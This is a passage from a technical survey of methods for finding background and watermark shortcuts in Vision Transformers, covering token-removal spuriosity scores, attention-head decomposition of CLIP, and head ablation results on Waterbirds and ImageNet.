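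Missingness bias also affects explanations that depend on removal. LIME hides random sets of regions and fits a linear model to estimate how much each region matters. When Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with eight fill colours, the top regions for different colours agreed hardly more than random choices would. Removing LIME's top regions changed the ResNet's predictions about as fast as removing random ones. Dropping tokens from the Vision Transformer requires no fill colour, and its LIME rankings clearly beat random rankings.

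The architecture explains part of this difference. Blacking out patches biased the Vision Transformer less than it biased the ResNet, but more than dropping tokens did. Retraining with half the patches missing also removed much of the ResNet's bias. However, a retrained network is a different model and may not have the original's shortcuts.

Dropping tokens may work less well on medical images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 models on medical image collections and compared how often the models predicted each class before and after masking. They measured the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when these frequencies do not change. On chest X-rays, black patches gave a divergence of 0.170. Attention masks, which stop the model from reading the hidden patches, only lowered it to 0.150,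 while retraining on masked images lowered it to 0.027.

These figures average over masking rates from zero to 15 patches in every 16, so they provide little evidence about the effect of dropping one token out of 196. The measure can also count a sensible change as bias, because "healthy" is a reasonable prediction once the patches that show the disease are missing. Even so, anyone who removes large areas of a medical image should not attribute the whole change in the output to the model's reliance on those areas.

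### Two scores for influence outside the object

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Solha Kang and colleagues use token removal to search for shortcuts. They drop one patch token at a time and record how far the model's confidence in the true class falls:

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the probability the model assigns to the true class when it sees the whole image, and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ is the probability without token $k$. The difference $\Delta_k$ is the token's influence, which is negative if removing the token raises this probability. Measuring every token's influence in one image takes 197 runs of the model, one with all the tokens and one for each removal.

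The method then compares the influence of tokens outside and inside the box that annotators drew around the object. The Average Token Spuriosity Index (A-TSI) uses the means, and the Maximum Token Spuriosity Index (M-TSI) uses the largest values:

$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{k \in \text{out}} \Delta_k}{\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}}\sum_{k \in \text{in}} \Delta_k}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \in \text{out}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k \in \text{in}} \Delta_k}$$

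There are $n_{\text{out}}$ tokens outside the box and $n_{\text{in}}$ inside it. Kang and colleagues interpret a score above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation.

Suppose a horse's box covers 40 tokens and a watermark occupies a single token outside it:

| Region | Tokens | Total influence | Mean influence | Largest influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the box | 40 | 0.40 | 0.0100 | 0.06 |
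| Outside the box | 156 | 0.39 | 0.0025 | 0.30 (watermark) |

A-TSI is 0.0025/0.0100 = 0.25, which suggests that the model relies mainly on the horse. M-TSI is 0.30/0.06 = 5, which flags the watermark. Averaging hides the watermark's effect because the other 155 outside tokens have a total influence of only 0.09.

A shortcut spread over the whole background can produce the opposite result. If each of the 156 outside tokens has an influence of 0.004, and the 40 inside tokens average 0.0025 with a maximum of 0.03, then A-TSI is 1.6 but M-TSI is only 0.13. Kang and colleagues recommend M-TSI as the more reliable score, but it works better for small marks than for backgrounds.

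Neither ratio measures how large the influences are. If the largest influence is 0.004 outside the box and 0.001 inside, M-TSI is 4, although no single patch has much influence. This matters in practice because removing the most influential token lowered confidence by only 0.03 to 0.06 on average, depending on the model. A high M-TSI is more convincing when the outside token's influence is also large in absolute terms.

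### Results on ImageNet

Kang and colleagues applied the scores to ImageNet's validation set of about 50,000 photographs. They left out 11,221 images whose boxes covered more than 160 of the 196 tokens. They compared three ViT-B/16 models: one trained with labels (supervised), one pretrained with DINO, and one pretrained as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images. All three models classified 26,317 of the remaining images correctly, and at least one model got the other 12,458 wrong. The mean scores were:

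| Model | M-TSI, all correct | M-TSI, at least one wrong | A-TSI, all correct | A-TSI, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

DINO has the lowest mean in every column, although the gap in M-TSI almost disappears on the harder images. M-TSI also varies widely between images. On the images that all three models classified correctly, its standard deviations were 0.64 to 0.76, so many images score far above the mean.

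Kang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that correctly classified images generally involve less reliance on spurious features. A-TSI was lower on the harder images for two of the three models. For objects that covered 81 to 120 tokens, M-TSI was also lower on the harder images for the supervised model (0.57 against 0.62) and MAE (0.53 against 0.67). Most of the overall rise in M-TSI came from small objects. For boxes of up to 40 tokens, the supervised model's mean rose from 0.88 to 1.63. Because the influence formula uses the true class, the scores for a misclassified image describe the evidence for the right answer, not the cause of the mistake.

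Small objects raise M-TSI partly for a statistical reason. If a box covers 10 tokens, the formula compares the largest of 186 outside values with the largest of 10 inside values. Even if influences were assigned to tokens at random, the largest would fall outside the box 95% of the time. With a box of 150 tokens, it would do so only 23% of the time. Kang and colleagues regard M-TSI as more effective at detecting shortcuts when objects are small, but this imbalance could produce the same pattern. A-TSI showed the opposite trend on correctly classified images, with a mean of 0.37 for the smallest objects and 0.64 for the largest in the supervised model.

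In some of the high-scoring photographs, the most influential tokens were on a watermark. Removing those tokens lowered the model's confidence, which is stronger evidence than a bright spot on an attention map. But the patches also contain whatever is behind the watermark, so erasing only the mark would be a cleaner test. Kang and colleagues show examples but do not report how many images were affected.

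**Classes.** The same three classes had the highest mean M-TSI in all three models, among images that every model classified correctly:

| Class | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space bar | 4.99 | 3.69 | 2.56 |
| Puck | 3.84 | 3.26 | 3.09 |
| Ping-pong ball | 3.35 | 4.83 | 3.18 |

These scores do not necessarily indicate a harmful shortcut. The box for "space bar" covers only one key, but the keyboard around it makes that key recognisable as a space bar. ImageNet also has a separate class for typewriter keyboards, with almost identical photographs. Pucks and ping-pong balls are often tiny, so the models may be using the players or the table. Neuhaus and colleagues count such cues as harmful only if they trigger the class without the object. Removing tokens from pictures that contain the object cannot test whether they do.

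The boxes can also be wrong or inconsistent. In one photograph of rapeseed, the box covers only a few plants, while in another it covers the whole field. A model that uses the rest of the field in the first photograph gets a high score even though it is relying on the core feature. After examining several hundred high-scoring images, Kang and colleagues attributed the scores to inconsistent boxes, other objects that often accompany the labelled one, very small objects, and classes that look alike.

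More precise annotation solves only some of these problems. Kang and colleagues recalculated the scores for 12,419 images using object outlines instead of boxes. The scores usually changed by less than 0.05, but they changed more for diagonal or sparse objects, which leave much of their box empty. Outlines also cannot show whether the context outside them is legitimate evidence.

Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned the three models to classify invasive breast masses in VinDr-Mammo, a public collection of mammograms. They compared tokens inside and outside the breast, and in some examples the influential tokens lay outside it, on areas such as fatty tissue of the chest. These examples show how a hospital could use the method, but not how often its classifiers would rely on such areas. The comparison would also miss any shortcut inside the breast, such as a metal clip left by an earlier biopsy,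 because it treats the whole breast as the core region.

### A watermark in the middle of the object

ImageNet contains a well-documented watermark shortcut that this analysis could not have found. Many training photographs of cartons have Chinese characters across the centre. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues added a similar transparent watermark to every validation image. The accuracy of a supervised ViT-L/16 fell by 6.2 percentage points over all classes but rose by 34 points on cartons. A larger Vision Transformer pretrained as a masked autoencoder lost 3.5 points overall and gained 30 on cartons. Adding the watermark changed the predictions, so these models rely on it.

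None of the original carton images in the validation set has the watermark, so removing their tokens cannot show how the models respond to it. Using the training images would not necessarily help, because a mark at the centre probably falls within the carton's box. A-TSI and M-TSI count influence from inside the box as reliance on the object, so the shortcut would make the scores low.

The shortcut also affects classes other than carton. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random character strings to 998 ImageNet images and tested 20 models, mostly convolutional but including two Vision Transformers. Chinese characters tended to raise the scores for classes with no natural connection to text, such as monitor, broom, apron and safe. Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits mainly raised the scores for classes where text is a reasonable cue, such as web site and book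 jacket.

### Two watermarks, either of which suffices

Removing one token at a time can miss a shortcut completely if the image contains the cue twice. Suppose a photograph has one watermark at the top and another at the bottom, each within a single patch outside the object's box. Either one is enough to raise the model's confidence from 0.40 to 0.95:

| Tokens removed | Confidence | Fall in confidence |
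|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | – |
| Top watermark | 0.95 | 0 |
| Bottom watermark | 0.95 | 0 |
| Both watermarks | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Both watermarks have an influence of zero. If the largest influence is 0.06 inside the box and 0.003 outside it, M-TSI is 0.05 and the image appears free of shortcuts, even though the two watermarks together account for more than half of the model's confidence.

This can happen in real photographs. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), ImageNet's carton images often have a domain name or timestamp in the bottom right corner as well as the watermark at the centre. That work traced a convolutional network's shortcut to the central characters, so it is an open question whether a Vision Transformer treats the two marks as interchangeable.

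A single large watermark can cause the same problem. Bykov and colleagues added seven-character strings at font size 30. If each character is about 30 pixels wide, a string touches at least 28 patches. Removing one patch leaves most of the text in place, and the model may still respond to it as strongly as before.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among contributors, would handle the two watermarks better. It averages a token's effect over all the orders in which the tokens could be added. The top watermark adds 0.55 in the half of these orders where it comes before the bottom one and nothing in the other half, so each mark gets 0.275. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their score leaves out such interactions, which take a lot of computation to calculate. Testing every pair of tokens would take 19,110 removals per image and would still miss a cue with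 three copies.

Removing tokens in groups takes less computation. Dropping each possible 3 × 3 block of patches in turn takes 144 removals and would expose many marks that cross patch boundaries, but not two marks in opposite corners. If the researcher already suspects a cue, they can drop all its copies at once. Jain and colleagues similarly removed people from a collection of everyday scenes and found that the Vision Transformer's predictions for the other objects changed less than the ResNet's.

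A researcher who does not suspect a particular shortcut can drop all the tokens outside the box together. In the example, this would remove both watermarks, and confidence would fall sharply. But it would also remove legitimate context, and removing so much of the image may bring back missingness bias. A large fall would therefore be a reason to search the background in smaller groups of tokens, but it would not prove that the model relies on a shortcut.

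### Checks against other methods

Kang and colleagues compared token influence with Grad-CAM by removing the tokens that each method ranked highest. For the supervised model, removing the top token lowered confidence by 0.06 with token influence and 0.02 with Grad-CAM. Token influence ranks tokens by exactly this drop, so its top token was bound to produce the larger one. Removing the top 20 tokens lowered confidence by 0.20 with token influence and 0.11 with Grad-CAM. This result is more informative because the token influence ranking does not account for the tokens' joint effect.

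They also calculated M-TSI from attention maps, which need only one run of the model. On correctly classified images, the attention-based scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the removal-based scores for DINO, but only 0.31 for the supervised model and 0.29 for MAE. Attention maps are therefore a poor substitute for removal in at least two of the three models.

In another check, Kang and colleagues used random noise instead of removing patches. For 4,375 images from 20 classes, they added noise either to the core region or to everything else. They divided the drop in confidence from noise outside the core region by the drop from noise inside it, then counted how often this ratio and M-TSI were on the same side of 1. The two agreed for 62.9% of images with the supervised model, 77.3% with DINO and 67.0% with MAE.

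This is modest support for the scores, because some agreement would occur by chance. For example, two unrelated tests that each flagged a quarter of the images would agree 62.5% of the time. Some disagreement is also expected, since noise covers the whole background and could disrupt two redundant watermarks together. The published percentages do not show which was right when the two methods disagreed.

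Kang and colleagues say they have not validated the scores against known spurious cues. A direct test would be to train a model to rely on a particular mark, measure M-TSI on images with one copy of the mark outside the object's box, and repeat the measurement with two copies. M-TSI should be high with one copy. If it falls with two while the model still relies on the mark, the drop measures the redundancy problem.

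## Splitting a prediction among attention heads

Removing a patch shows how much a region of the image affects a prediction, but not which parts of the network use that region as evidence for a class. A Vision Transformer adds up the outputs of its attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so a researcher can also divide the prediction among them. If a few heads carry most of the background's influence, the researcher can switch them off for every image without editing pixels or retraining the model.

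### The class score as a sum

CLIP multiplies the final class token by a learned matrix $P$ to get the image vector that it compares with captions. The token is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the vector of an image $I$ is also a sum:

$$M(I) = P z_{\text{start}} + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} c_{l,h} + \sum_{l} P m_l$$

Here $c_{l,h}$ is the direct effect of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is what the feed-forward block in layer $l$ adds. Each head's direct effect splits further into one term per token:

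$$c_{l,h} = \sum_i c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,\big(\alpha_i\, W_{VO}\, z_i\big)$$

Here, $\alpha_i$ is the class token's attention weight on token $i$, $z_i$ is that token's normalised vector as it enters the layer, and $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. To account for the final normalisation, Gandelsman and colleagues record its mean and scale for each image during an ordinary forward pass. They absorb the scale into $P$ and divide the remaining constant equally among the terms.

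To choose between "waterbird" and "landbird", CLIP compares the image vector with two caption vectors, $t_w$ and $t_b$, both of length one. The sign of the margin $M(I)\cdot(t_w - t_b)$ decides the class, and every term in the sum adds its own share to this margin. Take a model with three heads and these invented contributions, where positive numbers favour "waterbird":

| Image | Head A (shape) | Head B | Head C (colour) | Other terms | Margin | Margin without B |
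|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2, wrong | −1.0, right |
| Waterbird on land | +0.6 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3, wrong | +0.6, right |
| Waterbird on water | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +1.8, right | +0.6, right |
| Odd-looking landbird on land | +0.3 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.7, right | +0.2, wrong |

Removing head B corrects the predictions for both birds on misleading backgrounds. It also makes the model misclassify the last image, a landbird shaped like a duck, which the model had classified correctly only because of the forest behind it. Removing a head that carries a background shortcut should therefore raise accuracy where the background misleads and may lower it where the background helps.

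Splitting head B's +1.2 for the first image by patch shows where it comes from. Suppose the head gives the water patches a total attention weight of 0.5, the bird patches 0.3 and the shore patches 0.2, and that their transformed values would add 2.0, 0.5 and 0.25 at a weight of 1. The water then contributes 1.0, the bird 0.15 and the shore 0.05. The bird's 0.15 could still be background information, because a patch's token in a late layer may have picked up information from its surroundings.

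Ablation replaces a head's output either with zero, as in the table, or with its average over many images. The average still adds a constant to the margin, so the choice of images can affect the result. If head B averages −0.5 because most of the images show land, the waterbird on land gets a margin of +0.1 instead of the +0.6 it gets with zero.

To find where CLIP's direct effects are concentrated, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their averages. Replacing those of all the feed-forward blocks lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.25% to 74.12%, and ViT-B/16's from 70.22% to 67.04%. Replacing those of all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, which narrows the search in ViT-L/14 from 384 heads to 64.

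### Labelling heads with TextSpan

Gandelsman and colleagues use an algorithm called TextSpan to describe each head's direct effect in words. They collected each head's direct effects on ImageNet photographs and compared them with a pool of 3,498 short descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It takes the dot product of every description's vector with the head's output for every image.
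2. It selects the description whose dot products vary most between images.
3. It subtracts that description's direction from the head's outputs and from the other descriptions, so that the next choice adds something new.

For example, if "a lake" gives 3, 3, −3 and −3 on four images and "a dog" gives 1, −1, 1 and −1, the variances are 9 and 1, so TextSpan selects "a lake" first. With 60 descriptions per head, the selected directions preserve most of the model's accuracy. When the researchers kept only those directions from the last four attention layers and replaced everything else with its average, ViT-L/14 still reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet.

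A person then reads each head's list and assigns the head a role. Some lists are easy to summarise. The first descriptions for head 2 in layer 22 of ViT-L/14 (counting from zero) include "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station", so Gandelsman and colleagues call it a location head. Other heads specialise in shapes, colours, letters or counting. Head 2 in layer 20 is harder to name because its first five descriptions include "Image of a police car", "Picture taken in Laos" and "Desert sandstorm".

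TextSpan can find a cue only if the pool contains a description of it and the cue varies across the images. A head that responds to hospital tags would be unlikely to get that label from ImageNet photographs. The pool also reflects what the researchers had already noticed, because they asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of patterns in their first results, such as colours and letters.

### Removing CLIP's location heads

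To test the labels on Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues removed the direct effects of every head they had labelled as showing a geographic location or a type of place. Their main text describes replacing these effects with averages and their appendix describes zeroing them. They also removed 10 random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result:

| Model | All test images | Worst group | Worst group, best of five random draws |
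|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 76.7% → 83.8% | 45.6% → 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 73.1% → 84.2% | 47.7% → 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.0% → 84.1% | 37.2% → 43.3% | 37.0% |

Overall accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points in all three models. For ViT-L/14, most of the gain comes from landbirds on water, which make up about two fifths of the test images and improved by 25 points. Waterbirds on land also improved, from 66.2% to 77.8%, while the two groups with matching backgrounds changed by no more than a point. This pattern is strong evidence of a background effect, because a general tilt towards "landbird" would have raised accuracy on landbirds but lowered it on waterbirds.

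Worst-group accuracy makes the result for ViT-H/14 look weaker than it is. A more direct measure of the background's influence is the gap in accuracy between matching and misleading backgrounds for the same type of bird, calculated here from the published group results:

| Model | Gap for waterbirds | Gap for landbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 22.6 → −1.1 points | 50.5 → 36.8 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 26.9 → 14.3 points | 47.1 → 22.0 points |
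| ViT-H/14 | 32.6 → 19.0 points | 25.4 → 10.1 points |

All six gaps shrank. ViT-H/14's worst-group accuracy stayed low largely because the model often labels waterbirds as landbirds even when they are on water. It classified only 62.3% of those images correctly after the removal. That error has little to do with a misleading background, so removing background heads can't be expected to fix it. The gaps that remain in all three models show that the removed heads did not carry all of the background's influence.

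On ViT-L/14, the best of five random draws of heads raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points, compared with 25 for the labelled heads. On ViT-B/16, the gains were 6.7 and 11.9 points. Reporting only the best draw favours the random heads, which makes the comparison stricter. But if the draws came from all layers, most of the chosen heads would have had almost no direct effect, and drawing from the same late layers as the labelled heads would be a better control.

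### Vision Transformers without a text encoder

DeiT, DINO and most other Vision Transformers have no captions to compare their heads with, and many have more complicated architectures than CLIP's image encoder. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) addressed both problems.

The first algorithm, RepDecompose, works backwards from the final image vector through the operations that produced it. It splits the result of each linear operation into the parts that were added together, and stops when it reaches a nonlinear operation. This produces the direct effects automatically, even for Swin and MaxViT, which restrict attention to local windows or grids and merge patches between layers.

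The second, CompAlign, learns a linear map $f_i$ from each component's output $c_i$ to CLIP's space. Training makes the sum of the mapped outputs point in the same direction as CLIP's own vector for the image:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^{T} f_i - I \rVert$$

The second term, in which $I$ is the identity matrix, keeps each map close to a rotation. Without this term, a map could stretch a feature that the component hardly represents until that feature looked like the component's main role. Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that the maps preserve the relative sizes of features, within and between components, only if every map is a rotation or reflection with the same overall scale.

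The resulting labels are still rough. For DeiT, the researchers could check them against labels based on the model's own ImageNet class vectors, which need no mapping. On average, 18.5% of a component's top ten labels matched exactly, compared with 8% when all components shared one unrestricted map. Some of the other labels were near matches.

They also found that features rarely belong to a single component. Several components often represent the same feature, and in Swin and MaxViT individual components do not respond strongly to any feature. They therefore scored components instead of assigning each one a role. For "location", they used seven words, including "sea", "beach", "forest" and "marsh", and measured how closely each component's output along those directions followed that of the whole image vector. In each model, they chose the ten components most associated with location and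 not with birds, and replaced their direct effects with the average over Waterbirds. The accuracies before and after were:

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 98.5% → 97.1% | 73.3% → 81.5% | 78.7% → 88.6% | 99.1% → 98.0% |
| DINO | 98.5% → 94.4% | 80.0% → 91.1% | 83.2% → 94.3% | 98.2% → 95.6% |
| DINOv2 | 99.4% → 98.9% | 96.7% → 98.1% | 97.1% → 97.8% | 100.0% → 99.7% |
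| Swin | 98.9% → 98.9% | 83.4% → 87.1% | 89.3% → 92.3% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| MaxViT | 95.9% → 94.2% | 79.6% → 81.4% | 77.7% → 83.2% | 97.0% → 96.1% |
| CLIP | 92.0% → 81.4% | 50.7% → 74.6% | 53.4% → 74.4% | 94.8% → 85.7% |

In all six models, accuracy rose in both groups with misleading backgrounds and in neither group with a matching background, as in the three-head example. DeiT lost only 1.4 and 1.1 points in the matching groups, but CLIP lost 10.6 and 9.1, so some of CLIP's correct answers had probably depended on the background. The removed components may also have carried useful information about the birds, and the accuracies alone are not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

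The results also suggest that background information is more concentrated in DINO than in Swin. Removing ten components from DINO cut the gap between backgrounds from 18.5 to 3.3 points for waterbirds and from 15.0 to 1.3 for landbirds. Removing ten from Swin left about three quarters of the gap. Ten components are a smaller share of Swin, which the researchers divided into 134 components compared with 65 for DINO, but the difference also fits their finding that Swin spreads features widely. A search for one "background head" in a model like Swin could fail even though the model relies on backgrounds.

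Balasubramanian and colleagues do not compare these results with the effect of removing ten random components. The gains are unlikely to be only a side effect of removing any ten components, because the matching and misleading groups changed in opposite directions. Still, a random comparison would show how much of each gain is specific to the components they chose.

### Contrasting wrong predictions with right ones

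Choosing heads by their labels requires someone to read the labels. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, instead looked for heads that behave differently when the model makes a mistake. They used 240 images, all with misleading backgrounds, and divided them into those CLIP classified wrongly and those it classified correctly. For each image, they found the head with the largest direct effect on the choice between the two classes. They then compared the proportion of images in each set for which each head ranked first.

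Suppose one head has the largest effect in 50% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the right ones. The 40-point difference makes it a candidate for carrying the shortcut. A head with the opposite pattern probably helps the model recognise the bird. This comparison works only on images where the background and the bird favour different classes. When Yeo and colleagues used all the images instead, they confused the two types of head in ViT-B/16, and the resulting correction gave a worst-group accuracy of only 15%.

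Their correction has two steps. It replaces the output of the shortcut heads with an average, and it strengthens the heads that recognise the bird. For the second step, a language model lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and the method doubles each bird head's output along the corresponding directions in CLIP's space. The worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds show the effect of each step:

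| Change to the model | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Remove heads chosen by TextSpan labels | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| Remove heads found by contrast | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Strengthen bird heads | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Remove and strengthen | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both steps on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

The combined method has the highest accuracy in every column, but strengthening the bird heads accounts for most of the gain. On ViT-L/14, strengthening them gives 72.9% by itself, while removing the shortcut head gives 51.8%. Only the rows for removal are a test of whether the removed heads carried a shortcut.

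When heads are chosen by their TextSpan labels, much can also depend on who reads the labels. On ViT-L/14, Yeo and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 61.8% with this method, while Gandelsman and colleagues reached 72.9%. Their starting accuracies were only about three points apart, so different choices of heads could explain much of the difference, although other experimental details may also have differed.

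Yeo and colleagues then asked what the heads found by contrast do. They had CLIP name the background instead of the bird and looked for the heads that contributed most to correct answers. In ViT-B/16, the top head was head 6 in layer 11, while the contrast on birds had found head 10 in layer 10. Removing the layer 11 head reduced accuracy at naming backgrounds much more than removing the layer 10 head. Removing the layer 10 head also did little harm when CLIP had to name the bird and background together, using captions such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean".

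Researchers concluded that one head encodes the background, while another ties the background to a type of bird. When an image contains water, the direct effect of a background head would represent something close to "lake", and that of an association head something close to "waterbird". Removing an association head would then change the bird prediction without preventing the model from recognising a lake.

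The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is limited. A head that carries only a little background information would also have a small effect on naming the background. The two types of head can also overlap. CLIP's vectors for "lake" and "waterbird" are probably similar, so a head that writes "lake" would also raise the waterbird score. For gender and occupation, the researchers found the same heads in both roles.

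TextSpan labels do not reliably distinguish the two roles. In ViT-B/16, the top descriptions of the association head include "Tranquil boating on a lake" and "Serene garden pond", which make it look like an ordinary background head. In ViT-L/14, the descriptions of the association head (layer 23, head 14) include "An image with dogs" and "Majestic soaring birds". A person looking for background heads would probably leave this head in place and remove the location head in layer 22, which Yeo and colleagues identify as the head that encodes the background.

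On ViT-L/14, removing the heads with background labels helped more than removing the single association head (61.8% versus 51.8%), so the association head seems to account for only part of the shortcut.

Heads found on Waterbirds were much less useful on natural photographs. On the harder half of CounterAnimal, which shows animals in unusual surroundings, the full method raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, and removing the heads chosen by TextSpan labels lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points. One possible explanation is that CounterAnimal errors come largely from viewpoint and object size, according to the earlier analysis. Another is that the surroundings are legitimate evidence for some of the 1,000 ImageNet classes the model had to choose from.

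### When removing a head improves accuracy

A rise in accuracy after a head is removed does not by itself show that the head was responsible for a shortcut, because removing heads can improve CLIP even when nobody has identified a shortcut. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed each of the 144 heads of a ViT-B model in turn and measured how well the model matched captions to images. Their score averages the share of captions for which the correct image is among the top one, five or ten results. The best single removal raised the score from 79.9 to 81.1, and it rose to 82.5 when they suppressed every head whose individual removal had helped. On a separate test set, the score rose from 81.1 to 82.6.

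Lin and colleagues suggest that such heads may carry spurious cues or noise from the training data, but they do not identify any cue in their experiment. A modest rise in accuracy after removing a head is therefore weak evidence about what the head represents. The Waterbirds results are more informative because accuracy improves on images where the background is misleading.

A random control shows how much improvement to expect from removing any heads at all, but it has to match the original experiment. Yeo and colleagues applied both removal and strengthening to random heads. The control's poor results on Waterbirds could come from strengthening the wrong heads, so they don't show what removing random heads would do by itself.

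The same control gave the opposite result for gender bias. Yeo and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between images of men and women for the ten most biased occupations. In ViT-B/16, the difference fell from 74.0 to 43.9 points when they removed the heads found by contrast, but to 30.5 points when they applied both steps to random heads. Using random heads also left a smaller difference in the other two models. A drop in bias after changing a head is not enough to show that the head caused the bias. The difference between two groups can also shrink because the model has become worse at classifying both.

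*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* examines CLIP ViT-L/14 on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. The model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. The researchers identified four heads associated with gender and removed them. As a control, they removed four random heads from the same layers, repeating this ten times. Removing the identified heads reduced Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy by 0.42%. Removing random heads did not have the same effect. The results for age were weaker and less consistent, which suggests that the model spreads this information more widely.

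Even this comparison slightly favours the identified heads. The researchers tried 2,400 combinations of two selection thresholds and kept the one that reduced bias the most without lowering accuracy, using the same measure they then reported. They did no such search for the random sets. They acknowledge the risk of circularity and argue that the thresholds only filter heads whose scores they had calculated independently. Choosing the thresholds on one set of images and reporting the result on another would remove this advantage. Removing the four heads also reduced the original association by only about 5%, so most of the gender bias remained.

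All of these studies started with a known cue. Gandelsman and colleagues looked for location heads because they knew that Waterbirds has misleading backgrounds. Balasubramanian and colleagues chose "location" as the feature to score, and Yeo and colleagues used images already sorted by background. When Yeo and colleagues instead used CLIP's own guesses about the backgrounds, worst-group accuracy still rose to between 61.8% and 75.5%, but someone still had to specify which backgrounds to look for. The experiments therefore show that researchers can locate a known shortcut inside the model. They do not show that a list of head labels would reveal an unknown one. For the horse tag, a person would have needed to suspect that the model relied on text before removing the head that responds to letters.

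**Several roles in one head.** A label summarises the directions in which a head's output varies most, but the head may also carry other information. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) introduces a score for how well a head's TextSpan descriptions match its assigned concept label, and a low score could indicate a head with several roles. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) splits each head into finer parts by applying singular value decomposition to its matrix $W_{VO}$. This gives up to 64 pairs of directions per head in ViT-L/14. One direction in each pair describes what the head reads from a token, and the other describes what it writes to the class token. The method uses only the model's weights, so the labels do not depend on a particular set of images.

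TextSpan's descriptions of head 7 in layer 22 cover all four seasons. Gentile and colleagues found that the head's strongest written direction corresponds to winter alone, with labels such as "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". If a model relied on snow as a shortcut, they could weaken that direction and leave the rest of the head in place, whereas removing the whole head may also remove core features. Sparse features can also divide a layer's output more finely.

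Removing a head can also replace one bias with another. *Locating Demographic Bias* reports that neutralising a head biased towards one gender can shift predictions towards the other. This would happen in the three-head example if head B had been cancelling an opposite bias elsewhere in the model.

The decomposition credits the head that writes the final evidence, not the parts that supplied the information. Suppose a head in layer 8 copies a watermark's content into several patch tokens, and a head in layer 22 reads those tokens and writes evidence for "horse" to the class token. The layer 22 head gets all the credit. The layer 8 head has no direct effect through those tokens, so removing only its direct effect would leave the shortcut intact.

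To include indirect effects, a researcher has to switch the head off while the model is running, so that later layers receive the changed tokens. Muhumuza and Kalenzi did this with L8H10, but their null result was ambiguous because other heads may supply the same information. Balasubramanian and colleagues found signs of such redundancy in models trained on ImageNet, whose accuracy fell only gradually as the researchers removed the direct effects of more layers. Indirect effects are less of a concern for heads in the last layer, since only one feed-forward block follows.

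Swapping the background would test a suspected head more directly than looking at accuracy. Ghosal and colleagues already made pairs of images with the same bird on land and on water. A researcher could calculate each head's contribution to the margin for both images and compare the differences. With invented numbers for the landbird in the first example:

| Background | Head A | Head B | Head C | Other terms | Margin |
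|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Land | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −2.1 |
| Difference | 0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

Head B accounts for 2.1 of the 2.3 points, or 91% of the change caused by the background. Because the bird is the same in both images, the result does not depend on a text label or on whether removing the head improves accuracy. The researcher could then look for the earlier heads that supply head B with information about the background by switching them off one at a time, repeating the swap, and seeing which ones reduce head B's difference.

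## Finding shortcuts as concepts inside the model

A single attention head or neuron can carry several kinds of information. The CLIP head that responds to all four seasons is one example. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) looked at the images that most strongly activated neurons linked to hair colour, backgrounds or printed text, and found that these neurons responded to several unrelated things. Concept-based methods look for smaller units that each correspond to something a person can name, such as a bird feeder or a watermark.

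### Sparse autoencoders

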